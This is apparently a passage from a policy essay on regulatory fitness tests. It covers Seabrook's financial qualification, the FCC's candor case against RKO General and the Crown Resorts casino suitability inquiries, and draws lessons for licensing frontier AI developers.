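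### $72.1 million before the first test

New Hampshire prohibited utilities from charging customers for a power plant until it was in service, so Seabrook's owners had spent years paying for construction without collecting anything for it in the state. The state's supreme court upheld the law on January 26, 1988. State regulators had already found that Public Service Company would probably be unable to meet its obligations, including its payroll, according to an NRC (1988) order. The company filed for bankruptcy two days after the court ruled.

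The owners were then seeking permission for low-power tests, in which they would run the reactor at up to 5 per cent of its capacity without selling electricity. The plant's opponents asked the NRC to waive the exemption and examine the owners' finances first.

The commissioners agreed that the bankruptcy and the state law together undermined the case for the exemption, but they saw no safety problem that required a review. They reasoned that a company could make money by cutting corners at full power, because it might avoid a shutdown and sell more electricity, whereas low-power tests brought in no revenue and left "no rational incentive to cut corners". This argument is weak when the owner is bankrupt, because the company could not start charging customers for the plant until it got through the tests and so had a strong reason to hurry.

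The commissioners took the risk of abandonment more seriously. Even brief operation makes parts of a reactor radioactive. If the owners ran the tests and then failed to get a full-power license, state law would never let them charge customers for the cleanup. The NRC (1988) record of the vote shows that in September 1988 the commissioners gave the owners 30 days to document how they would pay for decommissioning in that event. In December the commissioners required them to set aside $72.1 million before they could get the low-power license, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Step Closer to License*. Several parties asked the commissioners to reconsider, and the NRC (1989) refused in March.

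This was a much easier question than whether the company would remain solvent. Engineers can estimate what it costs to clean up a lightly used reactor, and a regulator can check whether the money is available.

### Full power for a bankrupt company

In February 1989 the Massachusetts attorney general asked for another waiver, this time for full-power operation. The Licensing Board refused to send the request to the commissioners. The Appeal Board reversed that decision in August, reasoning that the owners might run the plant at full power for up to 18 months before they could charge customers for it.

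The commissioners rejected the opponents' request for a waiver in October, in order CLI-89-20. To get one, the opponents had to show that the case had special circumstances, that these undercut the reason for the exemption, and that a waiver was needed to address a significant safety problem. Wessman (1989), a director in the NRC's reactor office, later sent a copy of the order to a Massachusetts resident who had written to ask how a bankrupt company could run Seabrook safely.

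The commissioners held that the state law mattered much less once the owners had a full-power license, because New Hampshire could then let them charge for operating costs. They expected some delay but considered it ordinary. The ten most recent plants had taken an average of four months to get from a full-power license to commercial operation.

The commissioners also looked at the company's accounts, which the attorney general had submitted. Public Service Company had $91.7 million in cash and equivalents at the end of June 1989. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was $60.3 million, about half that of a year earlier. The commissioners thought the company could probably pay its share of Seabrook's costs until it could raise its rates. That was a reasonable reading of the figures for a few months, but they were little help in judging the company's finances over the decades the plant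 would run.

The result depended partly on who had the burden of proof. In an ordinary financial review, the company would have had to show that it could pay, but here its opponents had to show that it probably couldn't and that this was dangerous. The Appeal Board had reasoned that the danger was at least possible, because the commissioners had said that safety shortcuts at full power could "conceivably" bring in more revenue. The commissioners replied that a conceivable problem was not enough.

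The NRC's commissioners preferred to rely on inspectors because they trusted them to notice corner-cutting more than they trusted themselves to predict a company's finances. They promised more staff at Seabrook while the plant increased its power, and told the staff to watch for signs that cost-cutting was affecting safety. The owners also needed property insurance and had to meet the decommissioning rules before they could get a license. The NRC issued the full-power license in March 1990.

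Part of the order is nearly circular. The commissioners expected the license to make borrowing easier for the company, and they counted this as a reason not to worry about its finances. They were probably right about the borrowing, but a company that will be solvent only if it gets its license has a strong motive to hide anything that might delay the license.

### Does financial strain make a plant less safe?

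The evidence in these proceedings was thin. In 1982 the NRC had observed that utilities in financial trouble tended to postpone or cancel construction rather than cut back on safety. But that observation concerned unfinished plants, which a utility could stop building, so it shows little about how a utility in financial trouble would run a finished one.

The most detailed study was by National Economic Research Associates, a consulting firm. A commenter on the 1984 rule submitted it, and Wright's copy of the rule includes a summary. The firm compared the financial health of investor-owned utilities with what they spent on operating and maintaining nuclear plants, and analyzed their incentives. It concluded that a financial review before operation was unlikely to reveal anything useful about safety. It reasoned that cutting corners risked an accident and a long shutdown, which would cost a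 utility more than it saved, and that a utility with other power stations could more easily cut spending there.

The argument about incentives is plausible for a company that expects to survive, but less convincing for one that may not last long enough to pay for an accident. Spending is also an indirect measure of safety, because a plant can spend heavily on repairs after neglecting them for years. The commissioners said the study supported dropping the review for utilities but chose not to base the rule on it. They had much less experience with other kinds of owner.

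The review's record can't settle the question either. The NRC told the court in 1986 that no licensing board had ever found a utility financially unqualified, so there were no rejected companies to compare with the ones that passed. Seabrook was still in service more than thirty years after it opened, but it is a single plant, and the NRC gave it extra attention at the start.

Regulators have since tightened some financial requirements and loosened others. When some states opened their power markets to competition, reactor owners there lost the guaranteed rates that had justified the exemption. eCFR's *Licensee's change of status; financial qualifications* now requires a licensee to submit financial information at least 75 days before it stops being a utility. But in 2015 the NRC was considering a weaker test for new reactors, and Gerald Brock, a professor of public policy at George Washington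 University, encouraged the agency to go ahead. The agency adopted the weaker test in March 2026 for reactors licensed under its new rules. Applicants that are not utilities need only "appear" to be financially qualified. This should be easier to satisfy than the old standard, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates.

### What a financial test would ask an AI developer

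The reasons for exempting utilities don't apply to frontier AI developers. No regulator sets their prices to cover the cost of safety, and their customers can switch to a competitor. If they needed a license, they would be like a reactor owner that sells power on the open market and has to show where its money will come from. Some AI bills already base their coverage of developers on revenue, but a company with high revenue can still be short of cash.

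A regulator could start with the nuclear rule's five-year estimate. The developer would list what it expects to spend on testing, security, monitoring and incident response for as long as its models are in use, and say who will pay. Ordinary accounts would not be enough, because companies don't have to report safety spending separately, and utilities didn't itemize it for their rate regulators either. The estimate would have to include computing time as well as dollars. A safety team's tests need chips that can also train the next model or serve paying customers, so a developer could keep its safety budget intact and still leave the team unable to do its work.

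The cost of harm is harder to plan for than the cost of shutting down. The $72.1 million at Seabrook worked because it covered one specific job. An AI developer could also set aside money to close a service, secure or destroy its copies of a model, notify customers and help investigators. But no amount of money would retrieve a model that thieves had copied or that the developer had published for anyone to download, and no one can yet reliably estimate the damage from a severe misuse of AI. Insurance or a parent company's guarantee would help pay for smaller harms, but a regulator should not treat it as proof that the developer could pay for the largest ones.

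A financial test could be most useful for showing how much pressure a developer is under to release a model. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in cash and spends $400 million a month more than it earns, so its cash will last five months. If testing takes three months and reveals a fault that takes another four to fix, the company will run out of money before it can release the model. Its managers will know this when they decide how serious the fault is. A regulator that also knew this could require more capital before the tests began, or check the results more closely. It could also ask whether any loan or investment depended on a release date.

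Seabrook's present owner has its parent company's financial support during outages, an arrangement that would suit this problem. In its *Final Report and Order* (2023), the New Hampshire committee that oversees the plant's decommissioning fund (NDFC) set that support at $129.8 million for outages of less than nine months, with the same amount again for longer ones. A similar commitment would let an AI developer take a dangerous model out of service without putting the company at risk.

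None of this would catch a rich developer that rushes a release to beat a rival. Bork's distinction between having the money, which is a financial question, and spending it on safety, which is a question of integrity, applies here too. The NRC could leave the question of integrity largely to its inspectors, who could go into the plant and look. An AI regulator would need comparable access to a developer's staff, computers and internal records before it could rely on inspection in the same way.

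## RKO General: a broadcast license lost for lack of candor

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has never been able to watch broadcasters as closely as nuclear inspectors watched Seabrook. In 1981 it licensed more than 10,000 radio and television stations, each of which had to apply for renewal every three years. It depended heavily on what the stations told it, so it has refused licenses to companies that deceived it, even when their stations were well run. The best-known case is RKO General, a chain owned by a tire manufacturer. RKO fought from 1965 to 1988 to keep its stations.

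### The hidden shareholder at WOKO

The FCC's authority to do this rests on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc* (1946). WOKO, a radio station in Albany, New York, had hidden the 24 per cent stake held by a CBS vice president named Pickard and his family. Pickard had obtained the shares by promising to help WOKO become a CBS affiliate and to provide the free services of CBS engineers, a grand piano and some newspaper publicity. For about twelve years the Pickards collected the dividends while the company reported that other people owned the shares. Its general manager testified falsely about the shares at several hearings.

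The deception was meant to keep Pickard's colleagues at CBS from finding out. WOKO had provided good service, and the FCC did not find that the holders of slightly more than half of the stock had known about the deception or taken part in it. The FCC had forgiven similar lies by other stations. Brown noted in his study of the agency that it refused to approve a reorganization that would have protected the innocent shareholders' investment.

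Justice Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, called it a hard case but ruled for the FCC. He reasoned that the FCC could have rejected WOKO's application if WOKO had openly refused to name its shareholders, so it could also reject one that gave false names. He thought even a pointless lie could reveal a willingness to deceive the regulator.

When a licensee lies about a fact, the regulator has reason to doubt everything else it files, even if the fact itself bears on only one decision. If WOKO had disclosed Pickard's shares in its application, the FCC could have considered whether a CBS executive should own part of an affiliate. Because the FCC learned of them from other sources, it also had to question WOKO's reports on its finances and programs. A man who hides an investment from his employer won't necessarily lie about everything, but the FCC had more reason for doubt here because WOKO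 had kept up the deception for twelve years, partly through testimony at hearings.

Jackson wrote that the FCC might have been justified in deciding that WOKO's good service outweighed the deception and letting the station stay open, but that the choice belonged to the agency.

### What RKO did not tell the FCC

General Tire & Rubber Company owned all of RKO General, and T. F. O'Neil chaired both. In 1965 RKO applied to renew its license for KHJ-TV in Los Angeles. A rival company, Fidelity Television, applied for the same channel and accused RKO of reciprocal trading. General Tire did often buy goods from suppliers expecting them to advertise on RKO's stations.

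The FCC chose RKO over Fidelity in 1973, but made the renewal depend on what it learned about reciprocal trading in another case, in which rivals were challenging RKO's license for WNAC-TV in Boston. The next year it also made the renewal of WOR-TV in New York depend on the Boston case. In June 1974 an administrative law judge, who hears evidence and makes an initial decision for the agency, ruled for RKO in the Boston case.

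The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on corporate disclosure, was then investigating American companies that had made questionable payments and falsified their books to hide them. In December 1975 Community Broadcasting, one of RKO's rivals in Boston, asked the FCC to reopen the hearing. It submitted 640 pages of exhibits to support allegations that General Tire had bribed foreign officials, kept secret accounts and cheated shareholders in its subsidiaries.

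RKO replied in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". In February the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire told its stockholders about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO did not tell the FCC about those findings until May 14, four days after a court entered a settlement between General Tire and the SEC.

The settlement required General Tire to investigate itself and publish the results. In a report released in July 1977, the company admitted to bribery and fraud abroad and to secret cash funds for political contributions in the United States. It also admitted that RKO's stations had kept unreliable records. RKO still told the FCC that the commission could decide the Boston case without another evidentiary hearing.

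In June 1980 the FCC refused to renew any of the three television licenses. It ended RKO's right to run the stations as of July 4, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US steps up effort to strip RKO General of TV stations*, but RKO kept them on the air while it appealed.

### The appeal, ground by ground

The FCC had given three independent reasons for disqualifying RKO: reciprocal trading, false financial reports and lack of candor. It treated General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting as making all three worse. The federal appeals court in Washington examined each of these separately. Its opinion in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Mikva, 1981) is much more critical of the FCC than the result suggests.

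The reciprocal trading happened in the early 1960s, when it was unclear whether such arrangements were illegal if neither company had enough market power to coerce the other. In the Los Angeles case, the FCC had held that essentially the same conduct did not even count against RKO in a comparison with Fidelity. By 1980 it took the practice more seriously. Mikva agreed that the FCC could forbid reciprocal trading from then on, but said it could not apply the new standard to conduct that had ended almost fifteen years earlier. He also doubted that anyone could predict how RKO would behave in the 1980s from what it had done between 1961 and 1964.

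The financial reports concerned barter, in which a station exchanges advertising time for goods or services. RKO's records of these deals were incomplete, and its controller had tried several times to improve them. The FCC took those efforts as proof that he knew the reports were wrong when RKO certified them. RKO denied this in sworn statements, which the FCC dismissed as not credible without hearing any witnesses. The court held that the FCC could not decide intent without giving RKO a hearing. It also questioned why RKO would have lied, since barter reportedly made up less than 5 per cent of station revenue and had no effect on profit, and the FCC had admitted in 1980 that its own form produced unreliable figures.

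Although General Tire's misconduct was the most serious on the list, it made the least practical difference. The FCC had said that this misconduct alone would not disqualify RKO, and the court did not take the question further. Mikva was puzzled, though, that the FCC seemed to judge corporate station owners more leniently than individual ones. The FCC explained that a company can replace its managers and directors. The same reasoning later helped the operator of Three Mile Island.

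The court upheld only the FCC's finding that RKO had lacked candor. RKO defended its January 1976 reply as technically correct because it had argued only that Community had not proved its case, and the FCC conceded that it might be. But an FCC rule required applicants to report, within 30 days, any substantial change in the facts that might affect a pending decision, and RKO never corrected its earlier statements as the evidence against its parent accumulated. Mikva held that an applicant for a broadcast license cannot make its opponent prove every point, as an ordinary defendant can, but has to volunteer the facts the regulator needs.

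RKO also argued that nobody had misled the FCC, because newspapers had reported the SEC investigation and its rival Community had filed General Tire's annual disclosure in March 1976. The court answered that a rival's filing was no evidence of RKO's honesty. When RKO said its lawyers had advised it not to report the investigation, the court replied that a licensee eventually becomes responsible for what its lawyers tell the agency. It also did not believe that the lawyers had run RKO's strategy without its executives.

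RKO's best argument was that the FCC had never held a hearing on its candor. The court would usually have reversed the decision for that reason, as it had rejected the finding on financial reports. But the evidence on candor consisted of RKO's own filings and its parent's later admissions, which the FCC could compare without a hearing. Mikva compared the FCC to a judge who punishes contempt committed in his courtroom and needs no witnesses because he saw it himself.

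He allowed this shortcut only if the misconduct took place in front of the agency and was too blatant to deny, and the company knew what the agency suspected and had a chance to answer. Rivals had been accusing RKO of concealment since 1975, and RKO had answered the charge over several pages in 1977.

The court did not require proof that anyone at RKO had meant to deceive the FCC. Mikva wrote that it made no difference whether RKO was protecting its parent or the parent was withholding information from RKO. This rule is strict for a subsidiary whose own managers may not have known about the bribes, but it stops a corporate group from avoiding responsibility by keeping bad news from whoever deals with the regulator. RKO had certainly known about the SEC investigation, because it had asked its lawyers whether to report it.

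### Why Boston did not decide the other cities

The court upheld the loss of the Boston license but sent Los Angeles and New York back to the FCC. The agency had tied those cases to Boston before anyone knew candor would decide the Boston case. It had made the Los Angeles renewal depend only on reciprocal trading, a ground the court had now rejected. It had tied New York to Boston so the parties wouldn't have to argue the same issues twice, but candor had not been one of those issues.

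The lack of a hearing also limited the ruling to Boston. The FCC could skip the hearing there because RKO had been evasive in that case. It had not shown that RKO was evasive in the Los Angeles and New York cases, and each station had its own record of service to the public. The FCC had called the Boston station's record on news and local programs "mediocre to poor" but had made no new findings about the other two.

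RKO could not dispute the Boston finding again in the later cases. The FCC could give the finding whatever weight it thought appropriate, and Mikva suggested that it might prove inconsistent with RKO holding a license anywhere. But the agency had to reach that conclusion and explain it. The court accepted that a company's lie to a regulator is evidence about the whole company, but it wouldn't let the FCC treat that evidence as conclusive against stations whose cases the agency had not yet considered.

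### How the other stations were sold

RKO sold the physical assets of its Boston station for $24 million in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987). The sale did not include the license, so the buyer got little more than a building and equipment.

Congress saved the New York license that same year with a clause in a tax law. The clause required the FCC to renew the license of any commercial VHF television station whose owner agreed to move it to a state without one. New Jersey had none, so RKO moved WOR-TV to Secaucus and later sold it to the entertainment company MCA for $387 million. The FCC never decided whether RKO was fit to run the station.

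In 1985, the companies announced a deal for RKO to sell KHJ-TV in Los Angeles to Westinghouse. RKO would withdraw its renewal application, the FCC would give the license to Fidelity, which had been seeking it since 1965 (Los Angeles Times, 1985), and Fidelity would immediately transfer it to Westinghouse. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects RKO Deal to Sell KHJ-TV* reported that RKO would receive $212 million and Fidelity's 52 shareholders would receive $95 million. Edward Kuhlmann, an FCC administrative law judge, rejected the sale in April 1986 because he first had to decide whether RKO deserved to keep its licenses.

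In August 1987, an FCC administrative law judge ruled that RKO was unfit to hold the licenses for two television stations, KHJ-TV in Los Angeles and one in Memphis, and twelve radio stations. He found RKO dishonest to a degree without precedent in broadcasting. RKO appealed, saying that the judge had accused it of destroying an audit report that still existed and of giving misleading testimony that it had promptly corrected. RKO had also overbilled advertisers on its radio networks, but said it had discovered the overbilling itself and reported it to the FCC.

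The full Commission never resolved these disputes. On July 20, 1988, it approved a settlement that let RKO sell. Commissioner James Quello, who had opposed the case from early on, defended the result in *Statement on Settlement Agreement of RKO Broadcast Properties* (1988) as reasonable after such long and complex proceedings. He had called the original decision a "gross injustice" that overruled both the agency's own judge and its broadcasting staff in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1980). RKO expected $217 million from selling KHJ-TV to Walt Disney, which took over the station later that year.

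The settlement is hard to reconcile with the FCC's earlier policy. In 1977 General Tire had proposed passing its RKO shares to its 45,000 stockholders, and the FCC refused to consider the plan while the Boston case was pending. The agency had long held that a broadcaster accused of wrongdoing should not be able to sell its station at a profit, since it would then have little reason to obey the law. But in 1988, after 23 years of litigation, the FCC allowed RKO to sell stations that the agency's own judge had said RKO was unfit to own. A 2021 Broadcast Law Blog post describes the FCC as still able to block a sale by a broadcaster accused of wrongdoing.

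RKO's rivals had both helped and prolonged the case. Community found the evidence about General Tire and kept pressing it on the FCC, which had gone more than three years without acting on the request to reopen. But the rivals wanted the licenses, and Fidelity's shareholders stood to receive $95 million without running the station. A regulator that relies on competitors for evidence will get plenty of it, along with accusations that are useful mainly for bargaining.

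### The character policy of 1986 and its amendment

While Kuhlmann was still hearing the RKO case, the FCC limited the kinds of misconduct it would consider in future. Its 1986 policy statement defined the purpose of a character review as a prediction of whether the applicant would deal honestly with the FCC and follow its rules. It therefore considers any violation of the Communications Act or of its own rules and policies. For misconduct elsewhere, the 1986 statement covered three kinds of case:

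- fraudulent statements to another government agency
- crimes involving false statements or dishonesty
- violations of antitrust or other competition law connected with broadcasting

The FCC generally counted outside misconduct only after a court or agency had ruled on it. This spared the FCC from trying other agencies' cases and applicants from answering every rumor. The exception was conduct so egregious that it would "shock the conscience", which the FCC might consider before such a ruling.

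The FCC also generally disregards misconduct more than ten years old. It had tried something similar in the early 1950s, when the film company Paramount's antitrust history threatened to overwhelm a case about the ownership of television networks. Brown recounts that the agency decided to ignore an existing broadcaster's antitrust violations outside radio if they were more than three years old. It needed two further memoranda to explain this three-year limit, and then held that the limit did not apply when companies were competing for the same license.

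In 1986 the FCC also stopped comparing the characters of rival applicants. *Alden Communications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1990) quotes the FCC's explanation that it could no longer justify the cost. The FCC could still find an applicant unqualified because of its character, but an applicant couldn't win a license by showing that its rival's character was slightly worse.

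These rules would probably have excluded much of the case against RKO. By 1980 the reciprocal trading was well over ten years old, and General Tire had settled with the SEC, so there was no judgment against it for bribery. RKO's silence before the FCC, the only ground the court upheld, would still have counted in full.

The FCC reversed part of the policy in May 1990. The Roanoke Times' *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (1990) described this as the end of a Reagan-era rule. The commissioners decided to consider every felony conviction but declined to rank felonies by importance. In each case they would weigh the willfulness, frequency, recency and seriousness of the misconduct, the role of managers or owners, any remedy or rehabilitation, and the licensee's overall FCC record.

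### Misrepresentation and lack of candor

In *Fox River Broadcasting*, a 1983 decision, the FCC distinguished two kinds of dishonesty, both of which require intent to deceive. Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact, while lack of candor is concealment, evasion or some other failure to be fully informative. The intent requirement makes this definition of lack of candor narrower than the standard the court had applied to RKO two years earlier. The FCC can infer intent without a confession if it proves that a statement was false and that whoever made it knew it was false.

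A case about KUCB-FM, a noncommercial radio station in Des Moines, Iowa, included both kinds. The station's January 1990 renewal application asked whether anyone connected with the applicant had a felony conviction, and the applicant answered no. But the station's president, Charles Knox, had been convicted in 1987 of impersonating a lawyer and in 1989 of conspiracy, racketeering and embezzlement. He had diverted at least $31,181 from a federal grant meant for station equipment.

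Knox had filled in the application and signed it with the name of the vice president, Jamal Long. At the hearing, Long testified that he had filled it out himself, in a hurry to meet the deadline. In *Center for Study and Application of Black Economic Development* (Marino, 1995), the FCC's Review Board treated Knox's answer as a misrepresentation. It considered Long's testimony even worse, because he had tried to hide Knox's role from the judge. The board refused to renew the license because of what Long and the station's other witnesses said later, and it did not need to find that Long had known about the convictions when the application was filed.

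A licensee must also be honest about any earlier finding against it. *Reading Broadcasting, Inc* (Sippel, 2001) concerned a dispute over a television station in Reading, Pennsylvania. The FCC asked whether the station's president, Micheal Parker, had failed to disclose the "actual nature and scope" of misconduct that it had already ruled on. The case also considered whether the rival applicant had filed only in the hope of a settlement. A company that describes old misconduct inaccurately can therefore face a new candor case, even if the FCC might have forgiven the misconduct itself.

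### Applying the factors

The FCC's decision against Michael Rice, a Missouri station owner convicted of sexually abusing children, shows how the factors work. His companies made almost every possible argument in mitigation, and Garland addressed each one.

The companies said that no other owner had taken part in the crimes, but Rice was the only owner. They also said that he had committed no offenses since October 1990, but the police had arrested him in November. Four people who knew him vouched for his character, but only one mentioned the felony conviction and none seemed to know the details. The companies asked for credit for having excluded Rice from management, but the FCC found that they had not excluded him and had lied about it, so this counted against them. The FCC gave them credit for their good record of following its rules, but decided that this was not enough.

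Other cases with less extreme facts came out differently. Richard Richards, who ran a low-power television station in Arizona, had a felony conviction for marijuana offenses. An administrative law judge refused to renew his license, but the Review Board reversed the decision (Greene 1995). In 1984, before either policy statement, the FCC had declined to count a majority shareholder's murder conviction against an applicant. The crime was an isolated event from long ago, and the state had officially declared the shareholder rehabilitated.

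The preference for adjudicated misconduct produces odder results. In 1996 the FCC renewed the radio licenses of a company whose president and sole shareholder had been charged with possessing and exhibiting child pornography. The court had put him on probation without entering a conviction, under a procedure that let him have the charges erased. When Rice's companies complained that the FCC had treated them more harshly, Garland held that the FCC could reasonably draw the line at a conviction. The rule is easy to apply and protects people from unproved accusations, but it makes the FCC's view of a broadcaster depend partly on how a prosecutor and a judge chose to resolve a case.

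### Vague standards and political pressure

The main criticism of character tests is that officials can use them against people they dislike. Brown found evidence of this in the 1940s and 1950s. When the *New York Daily News* applied for an FM radio license, the American Jewish Congress submitted a study of the newspaper's editorials to prove that it was antisemitic. The FCC found the study too unscientific to be useful, but held that it could consider such evidence. It said that published editorials were past behavior, not beliefs, a distinction that a newspaper could fairly have questioned.

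The FCC went further in 1955, when it discussed new rules for amateur and commercial radio operators. Under the plan, current members of the Communist Party could not hold a license, and past members might have to explain themselves at a hearing. The plan would also have required "good moral character" and affected hundreds of thousands of people. The FCC said little about what danger these operators posed to national security.

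The 1986 policy is a good answer to much of this, because an agency that considers only deception, violations of its own rules and misconduct that somebody else has already proved has much less room to punish opinions. But the FCC can change a policy, and it widened this one in 1990. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants* listed four statements on the subject as of January 2025, the latest from 1992.

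The policy also limits only what the FCC counts as character. The Communications Act separately requires the agency to license stations in the public interest, a broader and vaguer standard. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of CBS, to Skydance Media. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. About three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris.

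That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks that the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel had made after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr warned that stations risked fines or the loss of their licenses. ABC suspended Kimmel's program the same day and brought it back within a week.

Neither episode depended on a finding that a broadcaster had lied or broken the law. Officials with broad discretion over AI model releases could apply similar pressure to developers. In the RKO case, the FCC had to publish its reasons, and a court threw out most of them. The FCC issued no order against ABC, so a court had no decision to review.

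## Crown Resorts: found unsuitable and allowed to keep operating

An FCC judge found RKO unfit to own its stations, and the company sold them. In October 2021, an official inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria found that Crown Melbourne, which runs the city's only casino, was not suitable to hold its license. The state let the company keep the license but gave an outsider power over its board for two years.

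Crown Melbourne is a subsidiary of Crown Resorts, which also owns casinos in Perth and Sydney. Two former judges investigated the group. Patricia Bergin reported to the New South Wales regulator in February 2021 on whether Crown was fit to open its Sydney casino, and Ray Finkelstein led the Victorian inquiry. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

### The suitability test

Victoria's Casino Control Act allows only a "suitable person" to run a casino. The Act does not define the phrase but lists what the regulator must consider, as Finkelstein explained in *Suitability and the public interest*, from the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence. The operator must be of good repute, "having regard to character, honesty and integrity", and must have enough money and business ability. New South Wales has much the same test.

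The test also covers the operator's directors, senior managers and associates, meaning the companies and people that own or influence it. This mattered in Sydney, where Crown's subsidiary had never run a casino and had no record of its own. Bergin judged the subsidiary by the conduct of Crown Resorts and the directors the two companies shared (Bergin Inquiry, *Inquiry under section 143 of the Casino Control Act 1992 (NSW)*, 2021).

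An applicant has to satisfy the regulator that it is suitable, and the regulator can suspend or cancel its license if it does not stay suitable. Victoria also reviews its casino every few years. According to an appendix to the Royal Commission's report, lawyers had advised the regulator that such a review was much like judging a new application. On that view, already having the license gives an operator little advantage in the review.

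Finkelstein thought the regulator should judge an existing operator mainly by whether it had kept to six norms. The operator had to obey the law, be honest, deter crime and immoral behavior in the casino, avoid exploiting gamblers, work to reduce the harm that gambling causes, and cooperate candidly with the authorities. In his view, an operator that broke one of these norms was becoming unsuitable, and one that had broken most of them was already unsuitable. This test is easier to apply than a forecast of future conduct, but it doesn't settle how serious each breach has to be.

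### Bergin and the unread bank statements

In July and August 2019 the Nine Network and several newspapers alleged that Crown had laundered money, broken Chinese gambling laws and worked with tour operators linked to organized crime. Crown's board bought full-page advertisements condemning a "deceitful campaign", according to *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024), a statement by Victoria's current casino regulator, the VGCCC. The allegations turned out to be largely true.

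Bergin found that criminals had laundered money through the bank accounts of two Crown subsidiaries, Southbank and Riverbank, from at least 2014 until the accounts closed in 2019. The bank ANZ warned Crown in 2014. Crown's former chairman described the two companies as inactive, although more than $500 million passed through them in 2019. Anyone with basic knowledge of money laundering could have seen the signs in the bank statements. The company secretary testified that it would not have occurred to her to "get down on my hands and knees" and read them, and the directors never made sure that somebody had.

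One employee had read some of them. In August 2019 Crown's head of anti-money laundering suggested an outside review by the accountants Grant Thornton, or more staff for an internal one. Joshua Preston, the executive in charge of compliance, decided against the outside review, apparently after lawyers advised that Crown could not keep the results privileged. Bergin had demanded documents by February 2020, but Crown did not hand over those about this episode until her public hearings had ended. Crown did not concede that money laundering was probable until the 58th of 60 hearing days. Bergin thought Crown might have redeemed itself if it had commissioned the review in 2019 and admitted what the review found.

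Her findings about China concerned the safety of Crown's staff. In October 2016 Chinese police arrested 19 employees for promoting gambling, and a court jailed 16 of them for nine or ten months, according to the Royal Commission's *The Bergin Inquiry*. In March 2014 a colleague had warned Jason O'Connor, who ran the business with high-spending foreign gamblers, that arrests were coming and said Crown should take its staff out of China for a month. Crown apparently left them there and suggested they collect outstanding debts quickly. By February 2015 senior executives considered China too risky to visit themselves. They relied on a law firm's advice that the work was legal and did not report the growing danger to the board's risk committee.

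Bergin also found that Crown had kept working with junkets, the tour operators who brought in wealthy Chinese gamblers, after learning of allegations that some of them had ties to organized crime. Crown replied that every other Australian casino did the same.

The money laundering alone was enough to make Crown unsuitable. The arrests alone might not have been enough, given Crown's commitment to change, and the junkets might have been enough if Crown had not stopped using them in November 2020. Crown had also left China, but its leaders were still slow to check a serious allegation about the company's bank accounts. "These are not historical deficiencies", Bergin wrote. She judged Crown on its response to evidence of wrongdoing as well as on the wrongdoing itself.

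To get the Sydney license, Crown had promised New South Wales that it would not let Stanley Ho, a Macau casino magnate, acquire even an indirect interest in the company. In 2019 James Packer's private company, Crown's largest shareholder, sold some of its shares to Melco, a casino company in which a firm associated with Ho had a stake. None of the directors who knew of the sale in advance remembered the promise. Bergin did not count this toward her finding that Crown was unsuitable, but said the regulator could consider it before accepting further promises from Crown.

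### What Finkelstein added

Finkelstein found that the misconduct went much further. The Royal Commission's *Overview* describes a plan, begun in 2011, to reduce Crown Melbourne's casino tax with deductions that its own lawyers considered improper or probably improper. Crown hid the nature of the deductions from the regulator, and paid more than $61.5 million in back taxes and interest after the inquiry exposed them. Between 2012 and 2016, Chinese customers also moved up to $160 million to Crown's hotel, supposedly for hotel services but really for gambling, in breach of Chinese currency laws. After the arrests in China, Crown knew that its staff in four other Asian countries were probably breaking local laws by promoting its casinos, but it let them continue because they were unlikely to face charges.

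He also found that Crown had bullied the Victorian regulator, given it false or misleading information and delayed its investigations. Crown claimed legal privilege over much of the evidence about the China arrests. The regulator therefore could not consider the arrests in its 2018 review of Crown's character, according to IMGL (2025), an association of gambling lawyers. Crown kept its license after that review.

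Finkelstein blamed the pursuit of profit, but he thought a second cause was more insidious. Many executives decided whether to do something improper by estimating their chance of being caught, and lawyers prepared arguments in case they were. This is particularly bad in a company whose regulator can inspect only part of what it does.

Crown had broken almost all of the six norms. It argued that it was now a new organization, and Finkelstein accepted that its new directors and managers were honest and capable. But the reforms had barely started, and Crown had begun them only because it had no choice. He wrote that the prospect of becoming suitable was not enough, because the law required Crown to be suitable already.

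Finkelstein disagreed with Bergin about what reform requires. She had written that a company might restore its character by removing the people responsible, provided they kept no influence over it. Similar reasoning let Three Mile Island restart under new managers. Finkelstein preferred an argument by Elise Bant, a law professor, that a company's character also lies in its systems, policies and habits. His view fits Crown better, because the misconduct had involved every level of the company for over a decade. It also makes reform harder to prove, since a regulator can easily check who has left but not how everyone else now behaves.

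### A manager with power over the board

The law at the time let the regulator cancel, suspend or vary the license, impose a fine of up to $1 million, or issue a letter of censure. In the Royal Commission's *The path to suitability*, Finkelstein dismissed fines and censure as inadequate, so the main question was whether Crown should lose the license.

During the hearings, lawyers for Crown's directors wrote to the responsible minister to argue against this. They warned that Crown might default on its debts and that more than 11,000 employees could lose their jobs, and concluded, "It is not in the public interest for Crown to fail." They did not send Finkelstein a copy, but the state's lawyers did. He called the letter "chutzpah" and considered its claims overstated, because the casino was so profitable that another company would probably take it over and keep many of the staff. Still, he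 accepted that even a temporary closure could significantly harm nearby businesses and a state economy already weakened by the pandemic.

His other, more important reason for not canceling the license at once was that he believed Crown had the will and ability to reform. He drew on an older British case about three gaming clubs whose owners had sold them after losing their licenses. The Court of Appeal held that the new owners' character had to be considered. But it also warned that cancellation would lose much of its force if owners could run a club disgracefully, make a great deal of money and then sell to someone respectable.

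Finkelstein considered suspending the license and appointing a manager to run the casino. He rejected this because the casino shared staff and facilities with hotels and restaurants, and because he feared that Crown would lose its incentive to reform. He proposed instead a special manager, who would leave the directors in charge of daily business but could:

- attend meetings of the board and of management
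- inspect all of Crown's books and records
- demand information from staff and directors, including legally privileged material
- order the board to do something or not to do it
- investigate Crown's affairs and report to the regulator and the minister

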